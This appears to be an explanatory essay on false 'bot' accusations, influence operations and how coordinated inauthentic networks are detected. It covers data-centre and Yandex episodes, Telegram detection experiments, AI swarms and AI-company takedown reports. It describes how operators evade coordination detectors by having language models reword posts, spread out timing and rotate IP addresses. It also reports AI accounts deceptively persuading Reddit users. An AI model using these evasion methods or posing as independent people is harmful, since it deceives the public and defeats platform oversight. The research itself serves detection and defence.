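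The stronger argument against using accusations as labels, which doesn't depend on Botometer, is that accusers came to use "bot" as a political insult. A detector trained on their accusations would partly learn which opinions attract insults. Adding more accusers would not correct this, because people who dislike the same opinion tend to make the same mistake about whoever holds it. One account in the data drew 1,321 accusations from 983 people, which could happen to either an unusually active bot or an unpopular person with a large audience.

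The data end a month after ChatGPT's release, so almost all the accusations concern accounts that predate fluent language models. Accusers today may be right more often because there are more machine-generated participants. But the signs of a bot are also subtler than they were when bots repeated themselves.

In *Multilingual Bot Accusations*, Fröhling, Li and Assenmacher repeated the study in nine other languages, using tweets from January 2011 to January 2023.

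| Languages | How people used the accusation |
|---|---|
| Arabic, Japanese, Korean | For automation throughout, often about computer games in Japanese and Korean |
| French, German, Turkish | For automation at first, then increasingly as a political insult from about 2017–2018 |
| Portuguese, Russian, Spanish | With insulting and political connotations from the start |

One Japanese player explained a win by saying that the opponent had only been a bot. A German user told someone to stop arguing with a "Russian bot". Platforms that learn to moderate such accusations from English alone would therefore misread many of them in other languages.

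The grouping is based on weaker data than the English study. The model that picked out accusations had an overall precision of 75%, but only 49% in Korean, where about half of the tweets it found were not accusations. In German, "bot" is also the past tense of a verb meaning "to offer". Fröhling and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label training examples and to classify topics. They checked the labels against human judgments but relied on their own spot checks for the topics.

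### How the accused and bystanders respond

There is less evidence about what happens after an accusation. One small sample consists of 24 commenters who were called trolls, Russian trolls or bots in 3,851 comments posted under political stories in Politico, the Washington Post and the New York Times between February 2018 and February 2019. Nineteen of them had expressed right-wing views. About half of the 24 had written something vulgar, divisive or conspiratorial, and the rest had made ordinary political arguments.

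Only one of the 24 accused replied to the accusation, writing "Nice try". About three-quarters did not comment again in that discussion. The charge may have driven some of them away, but others may never have seen it or never meant to comment again. Other people carried on the discussion in 18 of the 24 cases. None of the five accusations of being a bot addressed the accused. The accusers told everyone else not to engage, but most people ignored the advice.

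This seems to conflict with the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, in which a bot label sharply reduced trust in a message. But the researchers told participants that a bot had posted the message, and participants had no reason to doubt them. A rival commenter is much less credible. An accusation probably does more damage when it comes from someone who seems to have inside knowledge, such as a platform or a president, and such accusers can discredit thousands of people at once.

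### Chinese bots and American data centres

In May 2026, hundreds of people in Box Elder County, Utah, protested against the approval of the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data centre. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian television personality and the project's lead investor, responded on social media and Fox News by claiming "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were "proxies for the Chinese government". He later said that he had "no evidence" for this, and he now faces a defamation lawsuit (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*).

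The people O'Leary accused had turned up in person, so he could not plausibly call them bots. But his charge, like an accusation of being a bot, implied that their opinions belonged to someone else and needed no answer. Others made the same charge. In *The theory taking the rich by storm*, Brumfiel (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that technology millionaires were blaming China for local opposition to data centres while offering little direct evidence.

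There was a real Chinese operation, though. In June, OpenAI reported that operators had used its models to produce content about data centres under fake American personas. It linked them to a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government clients, and found no evidence that the content had spread much beyond the operation's own accounts. Renée DiResta, who studied influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, summarises the findings in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*.

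On 27 August, X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in a bot farm. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy in a way that X said "could manipulate a legitimate debate". The posts complained about electricity prices and strain on the grid, and some included cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. X did not name the accounts or say how many people had seen their posts.

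The next day's headlines differed widely. Moon's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (2026), in Engadget, attributed the finding to X and gave both numbers, 200 and 200,000. Bolt's *X Uncovers a Massive Chinese Bot Farm Pushing Anti-Data Center Propaganda* (2026), on the conservative site Townhall, reads as if the whole farm had been working on data centres. The boldest headline was *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, on Axios (Walker, 2026). X had said only that the posts could manipulate the debate, but "fueling" means that they were doing so.

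Walker's article was more careful than its headline. It cited a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, and a YouGov survey in which 47% thought building more was bad for the country and 24% thought it was good. It also mentioned the many real people filmed at local council meetings. But according to DiResta, politicians were soon describing 200 accounts within a larger network as 200,000 Chinese accounts manufacturing opposition.

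### What the researcher found

*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, looked for the posts. He searched Clemson's data from suspended X accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag in one of X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. The accounts had posted two or three times each before X suspended them. Nobody had liked, shared or answered the posts from at least 59 of the accounts.

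The dates matter as much as the engagement figures. The posts appeared about four months before the Utah protest. When the University of Pennsylvania asked its question in February and March, opposition stood at 49%. It then rose by 12 percentage points, after the posts Linvill found had stopped. If X's users wrote even 10,000 other posts about data centres in January, the bots' 90 posts made up less than 1% of the total.

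Linvill went further than his data when he told Business Insider that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers". People often read a post without reacting to it, so posts with no engagement may still have had readers, although a new account with no followers will have had very few. His search covered only posts with one hashtag and found 59 accounts, fewer than a third of the 200 that X mentioned. The others could have reached more people. Stan had not reviewed the spreadsheet behind the figures. X could settle the question by publishing the posts and their view counts, as Twitter used to do for some of its takedowns.

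Linvill thinks X probably suspended the accounts before they could attract a following. If so, the small audience is evidence that X's enforcement worked, and X's announcement in August described a threat it had already dealt with in January. The announcement had 3.2 million views by 1 September.

Several of those who promoted the story had something to gain from it. O'Leary had invested in the project that the protesters wanted to stop. X belongs to Elon Musk, whose AI businesses need data centres, and DiResta notes that OpenAI also has a stake in the subject. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee had already asked the FBI and White House advisers in June for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centres. In their letter, they cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. That figure measures how much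 opposition costs developers and is not evidence of who is behind it.

A claim isn't false just because its source stands to gain from it. OpenAI would have benefited from reporting a dangerous operation, but it reported one that had failed to spread, which makes its account more credible than O'Leary's.

### The case for taking the foreign effort seriously

The most detailed case comes from Alethea, a Washington company that sells intelligence about such threats. Its research on the first half of 2026 describes pro-Kremlin accounts that amplified claims about electricity costs, Chinese state media that republished satellite images of data centres built close to homes, and fake pages that appear to be run from Bangladesh. The New York Times relied on this research for a July article on foreign attempts to inflame the debate. Alethea argues that foreign actors look for a contentious subject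 and post large amounts of what people are already saying about it, so that the division grows by itself.

Richards accepts that the posts and accounts are real, but objects to Alethea counting accurate reporting as foreign influence alongside fake pages. Most of Alethea's examples repeat true reporting by American organisations such as PBS, the Wall Street Journal and the Brookings Institution, often for audiences outside the United States. Grouping these with fake pages makes the problem look bigger and casts doubt on accurate reporting because of who shared it.

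Alethea replied that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, probably because they don't need to. This is a fair answer for covert accounts. A Chinese operator who poses as a worried mother in Ohio and quotes a correct electricity figure from Reuters still misleads readers about how many mothers in Ohio are worried. The answer doesn't cover state media that publish under their own names, since readers can see the source.

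The disagreement over the activity's effects is harder to resolve. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", yet in the same analysis it warns that the activity, left unchecked, could lead to stalled permits and projects too unpopular to finish. Local opposition can cause the same problems without foreign help, so a stalled permit wouldn't confirm the warning.

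DiResta's argument for vigilance doesn't depend on an operation having affected this particular debate. She thinks platforms should remove failed operations too, because accounts left alone can build a following and look legitimate by the time they are needed. Her work on the 2022 midterm elections shows why average engagement can mislead in both directions. Twitter had removed six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, which had posted a total of 705,864 tweets. About 84% of the tweets received no likes, while the most successful one received 31,303 engagements. An operator who can post hundreds of thousands of times for almost no money can tolerate failing nearly every time, and language models make each attempt even cheaper.

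Still, DiResta sums up the lesson of that work as "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". She is a party to this debate, because she helped run a research partnership that Republicans accuse of censorship. But her caution here goes against the interests of her field, which gets more work when the public is alarmed. She also writes that some on the left made the same mistake about "Russian bots" after 2016.

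### The day the "Russian bots" fell silent

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google. Posts on X then claimed that supporters of the German party AfD, Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK had suddenly gone quiet because many had been bots running on Russian machines. Six of the most widely shared posts together had 6.3 million views. The American version was mockingly named "Operation Quiet Piggy", according to IBTimes UK's *'Operation Quiet Piggy' Goes Viral as Users Claim MAGA Accounts Went Silent* (2026).

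The mistaken claim about bots soon reached heads of government and became an argument for bombing. *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (Allnutt, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian president told a security conference in Warsaw on 12 October that there was less hate on social media "because there were fewer bots". Lithuania's prime minister wanted more strikes like those on Yandex to protect elections, according to *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers* (Vivdych, 2026).

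The reasoning made some sense. If an operation runs its accounts from one set of servers, destroying the servers should silence the accounts, so an attack would work as a test that needs no detector. But the test is valid only if the accounts really depend on those servers and someone measures what the accounts do before and after the attack.

The most popular evidence for the story was a chart from Cloudflare Radar, a public dashboard run by a company that handles traffic for many websites. It showed that Yandex's machines sent only 0.4% as many automated requests on 11 October as at their peak in the preceding two weeks. Most of that traffic comes from Yandex's crawlers, programs that read web pages so that its search engine can list them. Holnburger (2026) explains in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* that Cloudflare was counting visits to websites by bots whose operators it had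 verified. These bots share only a name with the fake people on X. CeMAS, the German research organisation that published his analysis, blames this confusion and wishful thinking for the story's spread.

Later versions of the chart moved even further from the data. One post with 674,000 views put Reform UK's logo beside the chart and claimed that the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contains no data on Reform UK. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a different chart that named no platform or source and showed activity around AfD falling by 30% and then by 56%. Zdechovský said the finding was telling "if confirmed", but the French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day under a headline announcing a collapse in pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity.

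### Graphika's test

Graphika, a company that maps online communities, had records of the accounts from before the strikes and published its findings in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published the Sunday before. A 56% fall would have left only about 18,500 posts.

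Graphika also found that the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% from one week to the next over the previous 11 weeks. With normal swings that large, someone who looked at enough parties, accounts and hours could find a sharp drop somewhere on any weekend. In Graphika's data, none of the communities named in the viral posts lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities, which the viral posts hadn't mentioned.

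People post different amounts on different days, so a Sunday is best compared with another Sunday. One British article overlooked this when it cited lower engagement with Reform UK politicians on "Monday, 11 October" as evidence, though that day was a Sunday. Crosscheck's *London Economic* (2026), a fact-check of the article, rated the engagement claim misleading and rated false the claim that the strikes had virtually eliminated automated Russian accounts from social media.

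Graphika's figures rule out the possibility that a large part of AfD's online support was running on Yandex's servers, but they don't rule out a small network. The number of active accounts fell by 15, probably by chance, but a network of 15 bots could have disappeared without leaving a clearer trace. Bots that only like other people's posts would not appear in a count of posts. The figures also don't show that AfD's communities contain no Russian accounts, since an operator can rent servers in another country.

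Crosscheck therefore rated the broader claim that the strikes had materially reduced Russia's capacity for influence operations as unproven rather than false. Holnburger makes the same distinction, noting that Yandex is an important part of Russia's digital infrastructure and that the damage could have longer-term consequences that nobody could have seen within three days. He adds that outsiders can't easily check, because platforms don't share their data on fake accounts. European law gives researchers a right to some of these data, but the procedure is slow and platforms often refuse requests.

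This story benefited opponents of AfD, Trump and Reform UK, who could believe for a few days that their rivals' support was partly fake. The data-centre story had offered the same comfort to investors and to Republicans who wanted faster construction. In both cases, a real event (a takedown or a series of drone strikes) gave people a reason to discount their opponents, even though it had no bearing on whether those opponents were real.

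### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in a 2018 paper on deepfakes. It describes how a person caught on a genuine recording can more easily call it fake as the public learns that convincing fakes exist. Accurate warnings about fakes add to this advantage.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno report five survey experiments, with over 15,000 American adults, on politicians who falsely dismiss true stories as misinformation. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians and then about how the politician had supposedly responded. Some politicians said that nobody could know what was true any more, which the researchers call invoking informational uncertainty. Others tried to rally their supporters by accusing their opponents of spreading lies.

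Both responses raised support for the politician, even among people from the other party, and worked better than staying silent or apologising. They worked when participants read about the scandal but were largely ineffective when participants saw it on video. General trust in the media didn't fall. The experiments predate today's AI video generators, so video may now offer less protection.

The bot version of the dividend differs in that the speaker denies that the critics exist and doesn't need to deny what they say. The results for text and video suggest that this will work best against online comments, which are text from strangers. Footage of a crowded council meeting is harder to dismiss, which may be why O'Leary accused the Utah protesters of working for China and didn't question whether they were there. The experiments were about scandals, so applying their results to bot accusations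 is an extrapolation.

The dividend can grow while the number of bots stays the same. Suppose a town council receives 1,000 online comments against a project, and machines wrote 20 of them. A councillor who assumes that 2% are fake will correctly count 980 people as opponents. If the councillor has just read that foreign bots are flooding the debate and assumes that half are fake, the count will leave out 480 real people. Because news about bots elsewhere affects the councillor's estimate, even an accurate report of a takedown can do harm if it omits how small a part of the debate the bots were.

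### Dismissing true findings

The opposite error is to dismiss bots and foreign operations as a myth because some claims about them are exaggerated. After Linvill called the data-centre episode a "non-story", people could easily have forgotten that Chinese operators had posed as Americans, as both X and OpenAI had found. The AI accounts on r/changemyview are a stronger warning, because they argued with members for months and changed people's minds. A member who had called one of them a bot would have been right, but others would probably have taken it as just another insult.

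False accusations make this error more likely, because people who have often heard "bot" used as an insult have good reason to ignore it. The comment sections of 2018 and 2019 suggest that many already did. This helps the operator of a real network, who can also answer a correct accusation by accusing the accuser, as people did in the exchanges that Assenmacher and colleagues found.

Researchers who expose operations can face the same treatment on a larger scale. DiResta's group at Stanford published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, including some on covert accounts run by Pentagon-linked contractors. Republicans in Congress and their allies accused such researchers of helping the government censor Americans. DiResta replied to one such charge that a State Department centre had sent her partnership 15 tips relevant to the 2020 election, that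 the researchers thought nine were worth a platform's attention, and that none included a request to remove anything. Her critics object to officials passing on tips at all, and one can share that objection without doubting that the foreign accounts were real.

The Stanford group has since closed, under what DiResta calls political pressure, and the State Department centre has lost its funding. X largely withdrew from the arrangements platforms used to share information about such networks. The Stanford researchers found dozens of accounts still active on X, including some linked to China, that Meta had already identified as part of influence operations. When X announced the bot farm in August 2026, it released no data to outside researchers, so Linvill had to search for the posts using a hashtag from a screenshot.

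## Can coordinated influence operations be detected as groups?

Linvill found the data-centre posts through an obscure hashtag the accounts shared. Platforms and researchers systematically look for such overlaps to find coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning groups of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. This method works whether or not a machine wrote the posts, so it can also expose fake accounts run by people.

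### From shared traces to a suspicious cluster

The researcher starts by recording which links and hashtags each account posted, how it worded its messages, and the minute at which each one appeared. The app that sent each tweet, which Twitter stored with the tweet, can also help. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) examines this record and reports that the accounts in 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021 used 3,877 different apps. Rewording a post with a language model doesn't change which app publishes it.

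Next, the researcher measures how much each pair of accounts overlaps. Busy accounts overlap more simply because they post more, so the count needs scaling. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested detection methods on the messaging service Telegram, where channels broadcast to subscribers. For each pair of channels they calculated

similarity = matching posts / √(posts by A × posts by B).

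Two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 200 matches have a similarity of 0.1, while two campaign channels with 196 posts each and 56 matches have a similarity of 0.29. When the researchers tried unscaled match counts, large ordinary channels ranked above the fake ones.

Researchers then have to compare the overlap with what chance would produce. Suppose one account posts 20 times a day and another 30 times, and the researcher counts how often both post in the same two-minute window. Two weeks contain 10,080 such windows, so if both accounts post at random times, they should share about 280 × 420 / 10,080 = 12 of them, give or take 3 or 4. If both people post only during the same eight hours of the day, chance alone gives 35, which a researcher who assumed random posting around the clock could mistake for coordination. Whether the pair looks suspicious therefore depends on how well the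 researcher has modelled ordinary behaviour.

One pair of unusually similar accounts is weak evidence of coordination. Among 10,000 accounts there are about 50 million pairs, so an overlap that happens by chance once in a million pairs will turn up about 50 times. Researchers therefore link every pair of unusually similar accounts in a network and look for clusters in which many accounts all match one another.

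Finally, people investigate the cluster, looking for evidence that the calculation didn't use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one such case. On 11 September 2025, about 70 apparently independent news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. All the sites ran on shared hosting, and someone in France had registered the domains within a ten-week period. More than 250 X accounts, most of them created in June and July 2025, promoted the articles. Independent newsrooms might all rewrite the same agency story, but that wouldn't explain why the sites shared hosting.

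### Why real people look coordinated

The comparison with chance assumes that accounts act independently unless someone is directing them, but people often act alike without direction. Fans push the same hashtag when an album comes out, and campaigners paste the same letter to their representatives. When big news breaks, thousands of strangers share the same link within minutes.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. One in ten forwarded messages had moved from one channel to another within about two minutes, with no known campaign behind them. On 13 June, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, the channels published 10,201 messages about the conflict, ten times the usual number. If two channels each post ten times as much, the number of two-minute windows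 that they share by chance rises about a hundredfold. A researcher who used a quiet week as the baseline would therefore mistake much of this chance overlap for coordination.

Better statistics reduce these errors but can't remove them, because some real people do coordinate. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) separates deliberate coordination from patterns that emerge when many people react to the same thing. Even deliberate coordination may be honest, as when a trade union organises its members. Kunst, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cyborg Propaganda* that the distinction between grassroots activism and automated operations is collapsing. A campaign could, for example, send its supporters AI-written posts to publish under their own names. The supporters would be real people who agree with every word, but one office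 would choose the wording and timing. Their posts would get a high similarity score, but that score can't settle whether anyone is being deceived.

As in tests on single accounts, a detector's precision depends on the share of ordinary accounts in the collection. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) contains accounts from operations that Twitter exposed, along with ordinary accounts for comparison. The collection for Bangladesh has 11 operation accounts and 929 ordinary ones, and the one for Egypt and the United Arab Emirates has 240 and 370. A detector that catches 80% of operation accounts and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary ones would have a precision of 32% on the Bangladesh collection and 96% on the other.

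### When a language model rewords every post

Operators once had to choose between copying a message, which is easy to spot, and paying people to rewrite it. Language models rewrite it for almost nothing. To measure how much this weakens detection, Antonakaki and Ioannidis added fake campaigns to their real Telegram data. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, and each channel imitated the voice of a real one. Every day, a channel published ten ordinary posts about the news, plus either one or four posts pushing an invented claim, such as that a fictitious relief group was diverting aid convoys. Because the researchers had written the campaigns, they knew which channels were fake.

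They then tested five signals. The last one in the table represents each post's meaning as a list of numbers, so that a post, its paraphrases and its translations get similar lists.

| Signal | Easy campaign | AUROC | Harder campaign | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy one text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | No link | About chance |
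| Timing | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | Reworded claims about a named group | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims with no names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator can easily defeat the first three signals by rewording the posts, spreading them out and dropping the link. Comparing what the posts mean still detected every campaign that posted four times a day, including those in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Using a language model therefore doesn't hide a campaign that posts this often.

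When the fake channels posted once a day in their borrowed voices, the ten channels that the detector ranked as most suspicious contained on average 0.3 fake ones, even though its AUROC of 0.87 looks respectable. An analyst who checked those ten would usually find no fake channels.

The similarity formula helps to explain this. The researchers scored each channel by adding up its five strongest similarities. Over two weeks, a channel in a loud campaign publishes 196 posts, 56 of them for the campaign. If each campaign post matches one post in every other campaign channel, each similarity is 56/196 and the channel's score is about 1.4. A channel in a quiet campaign has 14 campaign posts out of 154, so its score is about 0.45. In one week of July 2025, with no fake campaign involved, a tenth of the real channels scored above 0.44.

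The test was also easier for the detector than real conditions in some ways. The fake channels were two weeks old, did nothing to evade detection beyond the planned variations, and used a single model, Qwen2.5-72B. Real operators may age their accounts for months, but they also make mistakes. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) found a network that used various AI tools to change the voiceovers on its videos, but its accounts still posted identical sequences of hashtags at the same times over a long period.

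### Whose channels get flagged by mistake

The researchers also measured how many ordinary channels would be flagged if the threshold were low enough to catch 80% of a campaign's channels. Comparing meanings flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels for every loud campaign, but 16.6% for the quiet campaign with borrowed voices. With ten fake channels among about 195 real ones, the 16.6% rate would produce 8 correct flags and about 32 wrong ones.

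The detector wrongly flagged some groups of channels far more often than others. It flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 29% of those that compile open-source war reports and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Comparing words instead flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels (five out of eight) and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones during the war in June. The groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but the choice between two reasonable methods changed which side of the war looked like a covert operation.

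Channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat the same government's statements resemble one another even without secret coordination. A platform that lowered its detection threshold to catch less obvious campaigns would mostly remove such channels, and their followers would have good reason to suspect political bias.

### Testing detectors inside a simulation

Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors on simulated networks full of AI agents, because real platforms offer little ground truth. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulation in which a language model ran 100 channels, each modelled on a real one, while 20 official and state-media channels published their real messages. Traffic about the conflict rose and fell much as it had in reality, and the model's channels reacted to the outbreak of war without being told to.

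When the researchers added fake campaigns to this simulation, every detector failed. Comparing meanings, which had worked perfectly on loud campaigns in the real data, gave an AUROC of about 0.6, and catching 80% of the fake channels meant also flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 others. The fake channels published more ordinary posts here than in the first test, which diluted the campaign, but the main problem was that the model's background channels already looked like a campaign. They all read the same news and wrote in the same style, so a typical one scored about 40 times higher for similarity than its real counterpart.

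The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how well detectors would work today. It may better represent a future in which many people ask the same few models to write their posts. Real discussion would then become more uniform, and campaigns would be harder to detect.

The simulation also raised the problem of telling a campaign's members from people it has persuaded. When ordinary channels could see the fake ones' posts, some began restating the invented claims in their own words. The detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that did so in each run of one campaign, but it also flagged about half of the channels that hadn't, which weakens this evidence. Still, someone persuaded by a campaign will repeat its message, and from the outside looks like a member.

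### The warning about AI swarms

In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to hide coordination much better than past networks did. They define a malicious AI swarm as AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. They worry most about false consensus. If people who seem to be independent express the same view in many communities, others may change their minds to fit in, and the crowd's combined judgment loses the independence that makes it useful.

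The article's warning draws on separate pieces of evidence, and its 22 researchers did not observe a complete swarm at work. They cite laboratory studies in which language models changed deeply held beliefs, and elections in 2024 in which deepfakes circulated. They say the damage to democracy depends on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave.

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that adding 80 opposing AI agents to a simulated discussion raised the share of participants against abortion by 12.5% and against capitalism by 33.2%. Each message looked ordinary, and the influence was visible only in the overall shift. But the simulated participants were also language models, which may yield to a majority more or less easily than humans do.

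There is good reason to doubt that cheap text is enough to make an influence operation effective. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. They answer that the agency relied on people, whose cost and speed limited what it could try, and that it also wanted to spread distrust. These are fair points, but if the operation's main problem was that few people outside a small group saw its posts, writing them faster won't solve it.

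The same problem limits the idea that swarms could run millions of small experiments to find the most persuasive wording. To reliably distinguish a post with a 2.5% response rate from one with a 2% rate, an operator needs about 14,000 views of each. A million such experiments would take 28 billion views. The article does limit its claim to swarms with "sufficient signals", but a swarm would have to win a large audience first, and most operations never do.

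It also matters how people use the word "swarm". *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, proposes measuring each property of a swarm separately, as a matter of degree, because real operations will have some of them and lack others. A platform that Anthropic uncovered in Malaysia shows why. Its operators ran about a thousand fake X accounts from one dashboard, and prepared each account to look real before using it. Its sellers described it as a "real-time political operations ecosystem". The platform was more than an old-fashioned botnet, but Anthropic's account doesn't show that the fake users adapted their arguments to voters' replies, so there isn't enough evidence to call it a swarm.

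Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously scan live traffic for coordination too unlikely to be accidental, and that outsiders audit the results. Platforms would judge coordination instead of content, so they would not have to decide what is true. The researchers accept that operators will train swarms to imitate the patterns of genuine movements, and they aim to make manipulation harder, not impossible.

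The Telegram results suggest that this could work to some extent. An operator who has to cut each channel from four campaign posts a day to one needs four times as many channels to keep the same output, each with its own history and registration. A scan that catches quiet campaigns also wrongly flags many real channels, so public audits would have to report errors for each political community as well as overall.

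### What platforms, AI companies and outsiders can see

The article argues that nobody sees a whole operation, so its second proposal is an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would standardise evidence and publish verified incident reports.

| Who | What they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Logins, devices, internet addresses, all posts | Planning, and activity on other platforms |
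| AI companies | Prompts, drafts, internal reports, software under construction | Anything made with another model, and what happens after publication |
| Outside researchers | Public posts, links, website registrations | Logins, prompts and, increasingly, the posts |

Platforms have the best evidence that accounts belong together, but operators try to hide it. The Malaysian system regularly changed its accounts' internet addresses and cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser, so that the accounts would not appear to share an owner.

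AI companies can see an operation before it publishes anything. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian group of accounts that the company had banned. The Russian group mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the group using its models to create campaign material. According to Huo's NPR story *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the progress reports exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

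One of those campaigns centred on the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), Russian operatives apparently controlled it through an invented person, and the people they hired in Latin America did original research without knowing who employed them. A search for coordinated accounts would probably have missed it, since the researchers were real people doing real work. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described accounts promoting another such front, the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

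An AI company can no longer see an operation once the operator changes tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese operation that apparently went ahead without the company's help, using hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves. In *Full-Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, Josh Goldstein says that individual companies' efforts are critical, but that propagandists will move to "more fertile grounds", so policymakers need to watch the whole system.

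Twitter used to give outside researchers some of its evidence by publishing archives of the accounts it removed for suspected influence operations, including their complete tweet histories. As recently as 2023, anyone could download them by giving an email address, according to *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (2023). *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* reports that Twitter no longer offered these data by October 2026. Researchers who kept copies can still use them to test whether a detector finds the campaigns of 2021, but such tests reveal little about the campaigns of 2026, because all 43 operations in that study were in Twitter's archives before ChatGPT existed.

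The loss also means that outsiders can't check what platforms announce, such as X's suspension of 13,000 accounts before the November 2026 midterm elections. The old archives contained only the operations that Twitter had caught, but they at least let researchers examine its decisions.

### Who is behind a network?

Detecting that accounts work together doesn't identify who controls them, and the public tends to assume a foreign government does. *Politics and Propaganda on Social Media* (2024) counted 196 operations that Facebook's owner, Meta, had acted against. It linked 116 of them to states, and only 38 of those targeted another country. In the other 78, governments or their allies spread propaganda at home.

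Private firms make attribution harder still, because the people who run the accounts may have no political aims. Anthropic traced the 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and found that they took different political sides in different countries. Their coverage of Congo usually supported its government, which suggests that a client had an interest in the conflict. Anthropic could not confirm who the client was and found no evidence that any government had directed the work. An analyst who had seen only the articles about Congo might well have blamed its government.

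Investigators usually rely on a mixture of technical traces, language, and leads from other people to identify who runs an operation. Anthropic began one investigation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that studies the Russian mercenary company. The company linked an account in the Central African Republic to Politology, an influence organisation that Wagner once ran. OpenAI did not attribute its Russian case to a specific group, but said the evidence suggested a connection to the same organisation. Researchers without access to prompts or logins can often establish less. The Election Integrity Partnership's *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, which analysed networks that Twitter removed in 2022, warns that public data are not always enough to identify an operator.

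### Effort and effect

About 84% of those networks' 705,864 tweets received no likes. The partnership found that American influencers, politicians and members of the public still dominated the conversations the fake accounts had joined.

Investigators often describe an operation's reach with the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means that content stayed in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. Anthropic and OpenAI rated recent operations as follows.

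| Operation | What it produced | Category |
|---|---|---|
| LKM's fake news sites | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Two |
| Malaysian platform | About a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts, which local news outlets picked up | Four |
| Russian front in Latin America | Forged leaks and scripts for fake recordings | Five |

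The two operations that relied most on fake accounts reached the fewest people. The ones that spread further used a radio station, or fakes convincing enough for other people to pass on. The Russian case was the first that OpenAI disrupted at Category Five, and some of its claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The same pattern appeared within Iran's operation, where mass-produced comments drew few likes or replies, but seven invented journalists placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. That gave the articles a potential audience the comments never had, though the followers didn't necessarily read them.

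Anthropic says most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement. Its ratings probably understate what some operations could have done, because it stopped several before they had built an audience. Operators' own accounts tend to overstate their impact, because people who write progress reports want their work to look successful. The Russian operators told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories.

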